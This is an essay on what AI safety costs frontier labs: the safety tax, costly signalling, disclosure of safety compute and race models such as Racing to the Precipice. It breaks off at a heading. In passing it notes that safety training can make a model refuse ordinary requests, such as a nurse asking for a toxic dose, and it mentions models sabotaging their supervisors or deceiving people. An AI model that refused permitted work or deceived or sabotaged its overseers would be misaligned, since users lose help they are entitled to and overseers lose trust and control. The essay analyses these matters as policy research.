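# What AI safety costs companies, and whether they pay for more of it than competition requires

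## The costs of safety and the meaning of competitive necessity

AI companies spend money and time making their models safer. They test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, block some users and sometimes hold back a release. Some of this work pays for itself, since customers want reliable products and courts can make a company pay for harm. If a company does more than that, it must have a reason other than profit. The amount of extra work matters to outsiders because it is the part that might continue when safety and profit conflict.

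The companies are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete first for customers. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) still judged that growth poor. It came after a period when Anthropic's models had compared badly with rivals' in practical use.

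Labs need capital on a similar scale. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic held $131 billion and had commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, so it depends on investors staying confident for years. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) described OpenAI as stuck in a "down-round trap" after Anthropic's share sale. A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower valuation than the last. Researchers are scarce too. Fortune reported in the same week that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so. Labs also compete to be first. Anthropic's core plan, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, is to have AI speed up the building of better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this.

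### Five kinds of cost

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives an early list of what caution costs a company, and most of it still applies. The most obvious cost is research staff and computing power. A lab that assigns fifty researchers and a block of chips to finding ways to trick its model cannot also use them to make the next model more capable.

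Safeguards also add a cost each time someone uses the model, so the total grows with the number of users. For example, a lab might run a classifier, a smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous content. If the classifier uses one unit of computing power for every twenty the main model uses, the monitoring overhead is 5%.

Safety measures can also reduce performance. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars. A chatbot equivalent is refusing to tell a nurse the toxic dose of a common drug. Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to danger. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an openly available 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step, and briefly safety-trained it on 1,000 examples. They tried two kinds of examples, one with long written reasoning and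 the other with a short, fixed refusal. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

| State of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on reasoned examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After training on curt refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

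The refusal training took only ten minutes on eight chips but halved the model's accuracy, so a safety measure that needs little computing power can still greatly reduce performance. These figures don't show how much a frontier lab would lose, because Huang and colleagues used a deliberately simplified process, with one round of safety training added at the end. The loss also varied considerably between models. After training on the reasoned examples, a second model lost only about one point on the science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

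The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A lab that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival. Askell and colleagues tie the size of this cost to first-mover advantage, because the leader can secure scarce data, hardware and talent, and can make it harder for users to switch. They also concede that the advantage may be weak or absent in AI, since a late entrant can copy the leader's research and wait for regulation to settle. If so, a lab loses little by waiting, and its delay is weak evidence that it pays for more safety than competition requires.

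The last kind of cost is revenue a company gives up altogether, as when it declines to build a facial recognition system because of how governments might use it.

Salaries and computing bills appear in a company's accounts, but the cost of weaker performance, delays and abandoned products is mostly lost sales, which outsiders can only estimate.

### The safety tax

The extra cost, delay or loss of performance from making a system safe, compared with an equivalent unsafe one, is usually called the safety tax or alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to a talk that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and used the phrase to mean the gap between them. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

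In *aligning adds time*, a page from 2017, Yudkowsky estimated how much longer a careful project would take than one that cuts every corner, if both had the same ideas and computing power. He argued that the careful one would normally need at least 50% longer or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if it took six, the careful one would take at least eight. His evidence was an analogy with NASA, which has produced almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and with rockets, where most of the expense goes on stopping them from exploding. These analogies make a delay plausible but don't measure it, and Yudkowsky had in mind a far more powerful system than any lab was then building.

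The larger the tax, the more willpower it takes to choose safety. The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, whereas at the maximum tax a safe system is useless and the choice is between an unsafe AI and none. Between these extremes, Christiano thought people could either get companies and governments to pay the tax or do research to lower it.

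In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the safety tax for models that reason step by step as the drop in a model's average score on ordinary reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if the score did not fall. By this measure, the curt refusals produced a tax of 30.9 points in Huang and colleagues' results. At each step of training, one adjustment to the model's parameters would improve safety and another would improve reasoning. When the two conflict, Sun and colleagues remove the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning and keep the rest. On models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, they improved safety without loss of general reasoning ability. When the conflict is severe, little of the safety adjustment remains, so they also have to select the reasoning examples that conflict with it least and train on those alongside the safety examples. *Mitigating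 Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a simpler method that others have tried, which freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training.

This kind of formula covers only performance. A lab whose tax is zero by this measure still pays its safety researchers and loses weeks to testing. A company deserves less credit for accepting lower quality once its engineers know how to avoid it.

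### What a firm would do for profit alone

Competitive necessity is the level of safety a company would pay for if it had the same products, rivals and information, but its managers cared only about long-run profit. Such a company would still have reasons to pay for safety, because of customers, law, liability, staff or reputation.

Competition alone would lead a company to buy a fair amount of safety, since no bank will run its customers' records through a model that leaks them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model that covers such cases. The safety a developer gets for a given outlay is proportional to *p* to the power of −θ, where *p* is the system's performance and θ (theta) measures the safety tax. With θ at 1, doubling performance halves the safety that the same money buys. With θ at zero, performance does not affect safety, and below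 zero the two rise together. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low or negative where the market counts only safe systems as good ones, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast and dangerous.

Law and liability influence companies through expected cost, which is the size of a fine or damages award multiplied by its probability. Recruitment matters because, as Askell and colleagues observed, employees of technology companies care how their work affects society, and replacing those who resign is expensive. Reputation is also a financial risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's list of risks for investors includes both existential risks to humanity and Amodei's reputation. A firm that could lose money if its chief executive looked reckless would pay for some caution even if nobody there cared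 about safety for its own sake.

This level will often fall short of what the public would choose. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who did not buy the product. Askell and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Racing between labs may lower the level further.

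Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $40 million a year, but wins it contracts that bring in $30 million of profit and avoids $15 million of expected liability. The safeguard earns a net $5 million, so the lab needs no special commitment to safety to keep it. If the safeguard instead returned only $10 million in total, a firm that cared only about profit would drop it, and the lab would need some other reason to accept the net cost of $30 million a year.

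These numbers are hard to estimate. The $15 million saving might represent a 1% chance of a $1.5 billion judgment. If the lab's lawyers put the chance at 0.5% instead, the saving falls to $7.5 million and the total return to $37.5 million, so a safeguard that looked profitable loses $2.5 million. The lawyers were guessing at the probability, and nobody outside the company knows which figure they used.

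### Why nobody can observe the baseline, and three tests

Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without its founders' stated concerns. Managers in the same firm may also back a safeguard for different reasons, one out of fear for humanity and another to please a large client. Company statements are not much use for measuring these motives, because companies tailor what they say to the audience. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. A lab trying to hire safety researchers has an incentive to emphasize that willingness.

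Conduct is better evidence, and three questions about it can stand in for the missing comparison.

1. Do rivals do without it? If competitors with similar customers, under the same laws, skip a measure and keep their business, the market does not require it. The comparison misleads when the firms differ, since a lab that sells mainly to banks and hospitals may profit from precautions that would be wasted on a maker of entertainment apps.
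2. Does the firm bear a loss that outsiders can see? A cancelled contract or a late release is harder to fake than a promise, which is the idea behind what economists call a costly signal. Still, a loss this year can be an investment in next year's reputation, or simply a mistake.
3. Does the firm carry on when the cost rises? A company that adopted a safeguard when it was cheap has shown little. If it keeps the safeguard after a rival pulls ahead, profit becomes a weaker explanation, unless the benefits have risen too.

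Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made much the same point about the last of these when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. She told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also wondered whether American labs would rethink their guardrails as they faced more competition from open Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

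### Intentions, policies and obligations

Whether a company keeps a safety commitment when costs rise depends partly on how binding the commitment is. A statement of intent is the least binding kind. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 IPO. The motto was not legally binding, as Ortutay notes, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

A published policy goes further because it gives outsiders something definite to check. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, described it for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 as a set of if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain protections in place or delay the model. Such a policy is a company's safety framework. OpenAI's framework at the time graded risk from low to critical. The company could release a model only if the risk remaining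 after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind's framework was looser and let the company decide case by case which protections a dangerous capability required. Either company could rewrite its framework at any time.

An obligation is enforceable when someone outside management, such as a regulator, a court, or the other party to a contract, can compel the company to meet it. Karnofsky saw voluntary frameworks partly as prototypes for rules that regulators might enforce.

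Anthropic has a legal obligation to consider more than profit, but the company keeps most of the choice about how to meet it. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out its directors' duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Although the duty doesn't specify any safeguard or amount of spending, it gives directors legal room to turn down profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasted this in Ortutay's report with Twitter, whose directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 merely because they distrusted him.

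Enforcement is also uncertain. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent. Gadinis concluded that the trust might be unable to remove a majority of the board and has no say in everyday decisions.

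A binding rule that covers every lab protects the public better than one lab's promise, but compliance with it is weaker evidence of how much any single company values safety. Once the law requires a safeguard of every lab, even a firm that cares only about profit will install it to avoid the penalty, and the expense becomes part of competitive necessity. A lab that binds itself while its rivals stay free gives stronger evidence, provided it cannot easily reverse the commitment.

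## Safety spending as evidence of commitment

When a company promises more safety than the law requires, people usually judge its sincerity by what it has given up. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic, including its huge purchases of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that he said had helped safety and been "very costly to us commercially". They included strict filters against biological misuse, support for state regulation when that was unpopular, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that these decisions had cost the company a good deal, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

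Amodei's reply relies on a general argument:

1. Safety work costs a company money, time or sales.
2. It costs more, all things considered, to a company that does not care about safety than to one that does.
3. Outsiders can see that the company has paid.
4. So when a company pays, outsiders can conclude that it cares.

The argument depends on the comparison between the two companies. Without it, spending $60 million on a headquarters shows only that a company had the money, and nothing about its values.

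### Spence's model of signalling

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using the example of job applicants. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree, but not how able the applicant is. If studying is harder for less able people, and graduates' higher pay is worth the effort only to able ones, then employers can use degrees to identify able workers, even if their courses taught them nothing useful.

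In the case of AI, the applicant is a lab, the degree is a safety programme, and the employers are the customers, investors, regulators and recruits who would treat the lab better if they believed it was committed to safety. Suppose the programme would cost any lab $60 million a year. An uncommitted lab gains only reputation from it, so its net cost, before counting reputation, is the full $60 million. A committed lab also values the safety itself and would pay $40 million for that alone, so its net cost is $20 million. Each lab runs the programme if a reputation for commitment is worth more to it than that net cost.

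| Value of being believed ($ million) | Committed firm's gain from paying | Uncommitted firm's gain from paying | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −5 | −45 | Neither |
| 40 | +20 | −20 | Only the committed firm |
| 70 | +50 | +10 | Both |

Safety spending distinguishes the committed firm from the uncommitted one only when the value of being believed lies between 20 and 60. At 40, for example, only the committed firm pays for the programme, so outsiders who see it can safely infer commitment. At 70 both firms pay, so outsiders can't use the programme to tell them apart. At 15 neither pays, so outsiders would be wrong to take the lack of a programme as a sign of indifference.

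In the bottom row, the programme makes a cash profit of 10, so it counts as competitive necessity. In the middle row, the committed firm spends 60 and gets back only 40 in better treatment. It accepts the loss because it values the safety.

In the bottom row, outsiders would eventually realise that uncommitted labs also pay for the programme. Suppose half of all labs are committed, and that the 70 a lab gains from being fully believed falls in proportion to outsiders' confidence. If every lab paid, outsiders who saw the programme would be only 50% confident, which is worth 35 to the lab. An uncommitted lab spends 60, so some uncommitted labs would stop paying. Confidence in the labs that still paid would then rise to six in seven, because six-sevenths of 70 is 60, and one uncommitted lab in six would still be paying. So higher stakes can weaken the evidence without making it worthless. Every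 lab would keep paying only if outsiders already believed that at least six labs in seven were committed.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

A company can also incur the cost of a signal later, or only if it breaks its word. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or monetary loss, and describes four mechanisms that make signals costly.

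| Mechanism | When the company pays | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models before release |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Running monitors on its models |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Research into models whose workings people can interpret |

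Tying hands comes closest to what Spence's model requires, because the expected cost falls on firms that do not intend to keep their promises. Suppose a company that broke a public promise would lose $120 million of business if outsiders found out, and there is a 50% chance that they would. A firm that intends to break the promise expects to lose $60 million, while one that intends to keep it expects no such loss. But if the chance of discovery is only 10%, the expected loss falls to $12 million, and any firm that would gain $40 million from being believed will make the promise whether or not it intends to keep it.

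Sunk costs are easier to confirm, since people can check whether a testing facility exists. But they don't show that the company will act on the test results, because the money is spent either way. The facility shows that the company could afford to build it and expected something in return, which might be safety or a good reputation.

Ongoing safety spending gives outsiders repeated evidence of a company's commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% to the computing power they need. OpenAI can stop paying for this at any time, so it chooses each month whether to continue, and continuing gets harder if rivals without monitoring charge less.

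Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of the four. Research into interpretable models may later help engineers find ordinary faults, and a firm that expects to recover the money this way could fund the research without caring about safety. The research may still be excellent and worth encouraging.

### GPT-4's system card and the delayed Claude

CSET applied its scheme to two decisions from around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and what the company did to test and reduce them. Researchers found the card informative, but CSET judged that it did little to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. It was overshadowed by the release of ChatGPT four months earlier, which appeared to rush rivals into a race.

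Anthropic delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed this as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up potential future revenue. It interpreted the delay as an attempt to set industry norms rather than to gain market share later. CSET's brief judged OpenAI less favourably, although Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

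Holding back a product does cost much more than writing a document about one. On an investor's podcast covered in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei has since called the decision to hold Claude back "very commercially expensive". He said that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

The delay was a poor signal when it happened, though, because customers and regulators in 2022 could hardly give Anthropic credit for withholding a product they had never heard of. Most of what outsiders now know about the decision comes from Anthropic. Only the losses Anthropic expected show anything about its intentions, and it may have expected to lose much less than it did, because before ChatGPT nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. Even so, a young company that needed investors passed up the publicity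 of being first, which a firm interested only in growth would probably not have done without some other reason to wait.

### Safety work that pays for itself

The premise that safety work is costly refers to net cost, but outsiders mostly see gross cost. Suppose the $60 million programme also makes the lab's models more reliable, which brings in $45 million of extra profit for any firm that runs it. The uncommitted firm's net cost then drops from $60 million to $15 million. If being believed is worth $40 million, that firm now gains by running the programme too, so the programme no longer distinguishes it from a committed firm.

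Much real safety work also makes products more reliable. A monitor that stops a model from sabotaging its supervisors will also stop it from accidentally deleting a customer's files. Research into why models deceive people may also help stop them from inventing legal citations.

Outsiders may also misjudge the cost in the other direction. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional. A regulator might see a three-month delay as three months of lost sales when the engineers welcomed the time to fix bugs. Or a company might turn down a contract without anyone outside hearing about it.

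### What a rich company can afford

Spence's model also assumes that the programme is more expensive for the uncommitted firm. This can fail when firms differ in wealth, because a company that funds a programme gives up whatever else it would have done with the money. Spending $60 million might force a lab that is close to running out of money to cancel a training run, but it would make very little difference to Anthropic, which has $131 billion in hand. A rich firm that doesn't care about safety may therefore give up less by funding the programme than a poor firm that does care.

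Growth also makes a company's reputation more valuable. Suppose a reputation for commitment to safety adds profit equal to 1% of a company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion, so the reputation would have been worth $45 million. A $60 million safety programme would then have distinguished a committed firm of that size from an uncommitted one, which would not spend more than it gained. At the annualized revenue of the third quarter of 2026, about $67 billion, the reputation would be worth $670 million, and either kind of firm would spend the $60 million. The programme would have to grow with the company to remain evidence of commitment.

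A safety budget would have to grow very fast to keep its share of an AI company's spending. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). A $43 million safety project would have equaled a tenth of the 2023 figure, but only about 0.1% of the current annual rate of close to $40 billion. A company can therefore announce a record safety budget every year while safety takes a shrinking share of its resources, so the share is usually more informative than the amount.

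A firm may be committed to safety but unable to pay for it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) points out that companies can send cheap signals without changing their behaviour much, while expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. If the firms that send expensive signals go out of business, outsiders would see only the survivors' cheap ones and could wrongly conclude that no firm in the industry had ever been committed to safety.

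### Faking the signal

Rosenstock uses "fakeability" to mean how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for. A page of ethical principles is very easy to fake, so Rosenstock argues that such statements cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. To do so, they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour.

Spending is harder to fake than words, but a company can relabel it. For example, a team that trains a model to follow instructions more closely makes the product better and arguably safer, so the company can file the team under product development or under safety. If an uncommitted lab can move $60 million of existing work under the safety heading by paying only for a reorganisation, the cost difference in Spence's model disappears and every lab will report a large safety programme.

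Companies are more tempted to do this once outsiders start to use the number. Rosenstock observes that when companies know which signal earns a reward, the signal can become a weaker indication of what it originally meant. A lab might also do real safety work but favour projects that make good announcements over dull ones that would reduce more risk.

Even real, costly spending would not show that a company's safety work is good enough, because the company may be sincere about safety but wrong about what it requires. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial cost and having a relatively strong safety culture, but he considers that culture inadequate to the danger.

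### What companies disclose

Employers in Spence's model can check the degree, but safety spending is much harder to check because AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The best records so far have come from companies that had to publish detailed accounts because they were selling shares to the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, used such documents to break down the costs of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic, it relied on press reports of the company's own projections, and it calls those estimates somewhat speculative.

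| Costs in $ million (share of total) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and development | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Computing power for serving users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | counted with staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
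| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

This breakdown has no row for safety, and its costs would be spread across the other rows. A safety researcher's salary belongs under staff, the researcher's experiments belong under research computing, and a classifier that screens customers' requests adds to the cost of serving users. Two labs with the same figures in every row could therefore be spending very different amounts on safety.

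Safety spending is hardest for outsiders to see in the research row. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, made up 9.6% of research spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The other 77% to 90% went on experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. Any safety experiments would be in that remainder. Outsiders can estimate the cost of a final run from the model's size and training data and the speed and rental price of the chips, but they have no comparable way to estimate the cost of safety experiments.

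Denain and Wu hoped for better data once the large American labs sold shares. Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss arose, as Mowshowitz explained, because Anthropic's rising share price forced the company to revalue notes it had issued to investors, so it is not evidence that Anthropic put its mission before profit. The company's cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

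Anthropic has published one direct figure, an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI models used about 12%. If that week was typical, Anthropic spent at most about $600 million on computing for safety work that quarter. That would be 6% of the nearly $10 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure, if all of it had gone to research.

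This is more information than outsiders usually get, but it covers only one week, and the company itself chose the week and classified the data. The figure also leaves out salaries, sales lost to delays and any loss of quality. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic presents its numbers as a snapshot and says it expects they would shift if labs coordinated to slow down.

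Outsiders also cannot compare the 6% with OpenAI's 20% for monitoring, or with the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023, because each figure is a share of a different total.

### Counting published research

Because there is so little financial data, some outsiders have looked at what the labs publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, which begins in 2023. Finke gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, about making models more capable, or about something else. Finke counted work as safety research if the estimated probability that it was about safety was above 50%, then fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time.

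The share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's decline very robust and the biggest surprise in the data. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company was mostly a product of 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because the labs' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

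The count also misses some safety research. One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not collected, and named fifteen posts that appeared only there. Fifteen is a lot compared with a total of 86, so leaving them out would make Anthropic's safety share look too low. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look small next to labs that do no such work. Finke thought the method's biggest fault was that it gives every item equal weight, so a short post counts as much as a year-long project.

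A more basic objection is that labs publish their safety research and keep most of their capability research secret. If a lab completes 20 safety projects and 180 capability projects in a year, and publishes all of the safety work but only 20 of the capability projects, safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its research. If it publishes only five capability projects the next year, the safety share of its publications rises to 80%, even if it does the same mix of research. Finke replied that successful capability results ought to appear after about six months, but the critic answered that frontier labs rarely share them at all.

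I expect the distortion to differ between labs and over time, which would make the trends unreliable as well as the levels. Finke's count is reasonable evidence of what each lab chooses to show the public.

### How to make spending verifiable

Computing power is the most promising place to start. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a post in which Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are physical objects, and the software that assigns work to them can record what each one did.

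*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system that would use such records to verify a slowdown in AI development. Much of the system would work equally well for checking safety spending. Each company would log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours, chip type, kind of work, user and model. It would then classify each job by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals. In one example, a slowdown reduces capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%.

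Dean and Larsen do not think logs alone would be enough, because a company under pressure would look for loopholes. They believe stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% of a company's computing power. That may be good enough to detect a fall from 66% to 20%, but it is much less helpful for checking a safety share like Anthropic's, because the error would be at least as large as the entire share Anthropic reported.

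A shared definition would make relabelling harder. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want one that still works when companies change or reframe their activities to escape it. The safest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but then no company could get credit for safety. They therefore exclude narrow safety work and some other activities, and count doubtful cases as capabilities. This rule would probably understate the safety share, which is better than overstating it if the figure is used as evidence. A lab that reported a safety share of 6% under this rule would deserve more trust than one that reported 15% under its own definition.

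Someone independent would then have to check the records, but the information that would prove a company's case may also help its competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this conflict in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had unusually deep access to the company and could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can tell which findings they have to take on trust.

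Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without releasing all the evidence behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to have outside assessors embedded in the company. Brundage also points to chemical factories, where inspectors check for weapons production while protecting trade secrets. The paper suggests trial runs to show whether similar inspections could work for AI, much as American and Soviet scientists once tested together whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions.

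Governments could also require every lab to disclose the same information, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage by disclosing first. A disclosure rule would leave each lab free to choose how much to spend on safety, unlike a law that fixed the amount, and would let outsiders compare the labs' choices.

Finally, Brundage suggests paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, as the American securities regulator does for financial fraud. Rewards would raise the chance that a dishonest company gets caught. In the earlier example of a broken promise with a $120 million penalty, raising that chance from 10% to 50% increases the expected cost of lying from $12 million to $60 million. A firm that stood to gain $40 million from being believed would no longer expect to profit from lying.

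## What economic models predict about safety under competition

Economists can work out what a lab that cares only about profit would do under stated assumptions, even though nobody can observe one. Some models predict that competition drives safety down until disaster is likely, while others predict that it leads companies to spend more on safety than is good for the industry's profits.

### Why a close rival makes the leader cut safety

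The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is its speed if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

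A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the teams hate losing to each other. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader chooses Δ/*e*, the highest safety level that does not give the second team a reason to overtake, or total safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

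For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.7, its rival's is 0.5, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.1. The rival could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, and it would do so because it prefers a nearly 40% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.5. The rival cannot beat that even with no precautions, so the leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the capability gap were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the chance would be 50%. With the original gap but half the enmity, it would be 60%.

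More teams make a close race more likely, which raises the risk of disaster. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information about capability also raises the risk. If neither of two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chance would be 50% rather than 67%.

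These teams have no customers or regulators, and each chooses its safety level only once. They have a selfish reason to be careful, since a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, but they still cut safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which losing is less bad because every team promises to give away part of its winnings. If the winner gives half to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own profits, enmity is in effect halved, and the leader in the example above can double its safety level to 0.4. But the teams have to trust the promise, and a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore a court that tried to enforce it.

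### Helping the leader or the laggard

If a narrow lead is dangerous, helping the second-placed lab catch up could make everyone less safe. Jensen and colleagues examined this in a model where one of two developers buys computing power at half price. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. The better a developer performs relative to its rival, the more likely it is to win, and a disaster harms both.

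The result depends on θ, which measures the safety tax. When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. A subsidy to the laggard then narrows the gap and puts more pressure on the leader to cut corners. A subsidy to the leader relieves that pressure and gives a safer result, although at the highest values of θ in the paper's example, subsidising neither developer was safest.

When θ is low, both developers are willing to pay for safety, but a laggard that falls too far behind will cut corners to stay in the race. If either developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is then safer than helping the leader. If only the winner can cause one, the laggard's shortcuts matter less, and helping the leader is safer whenever θ is above −1.

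The effect of a computing subsidy also depends on its size. A developer that gets its computing power almost free can win easily and still afford a high level of safety, whether it started ahead or behind, but a moderate subsidy may only intensify the race.

In this model, helping the more careful developer reliably makes the outcome safer only if the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the careful developer is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, helping it often makes the outcome less safe, because its rival takes less care in order to keep up. This weakens the argument that a careful lab makes AI safer just by being among the leaders.

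Jensen and colleagues could not prove these results, because the equations were too complex. They had a computer solve the model for many combinations of values and kept the patterns that held every time.

### Racing for a prize under a shared hazard

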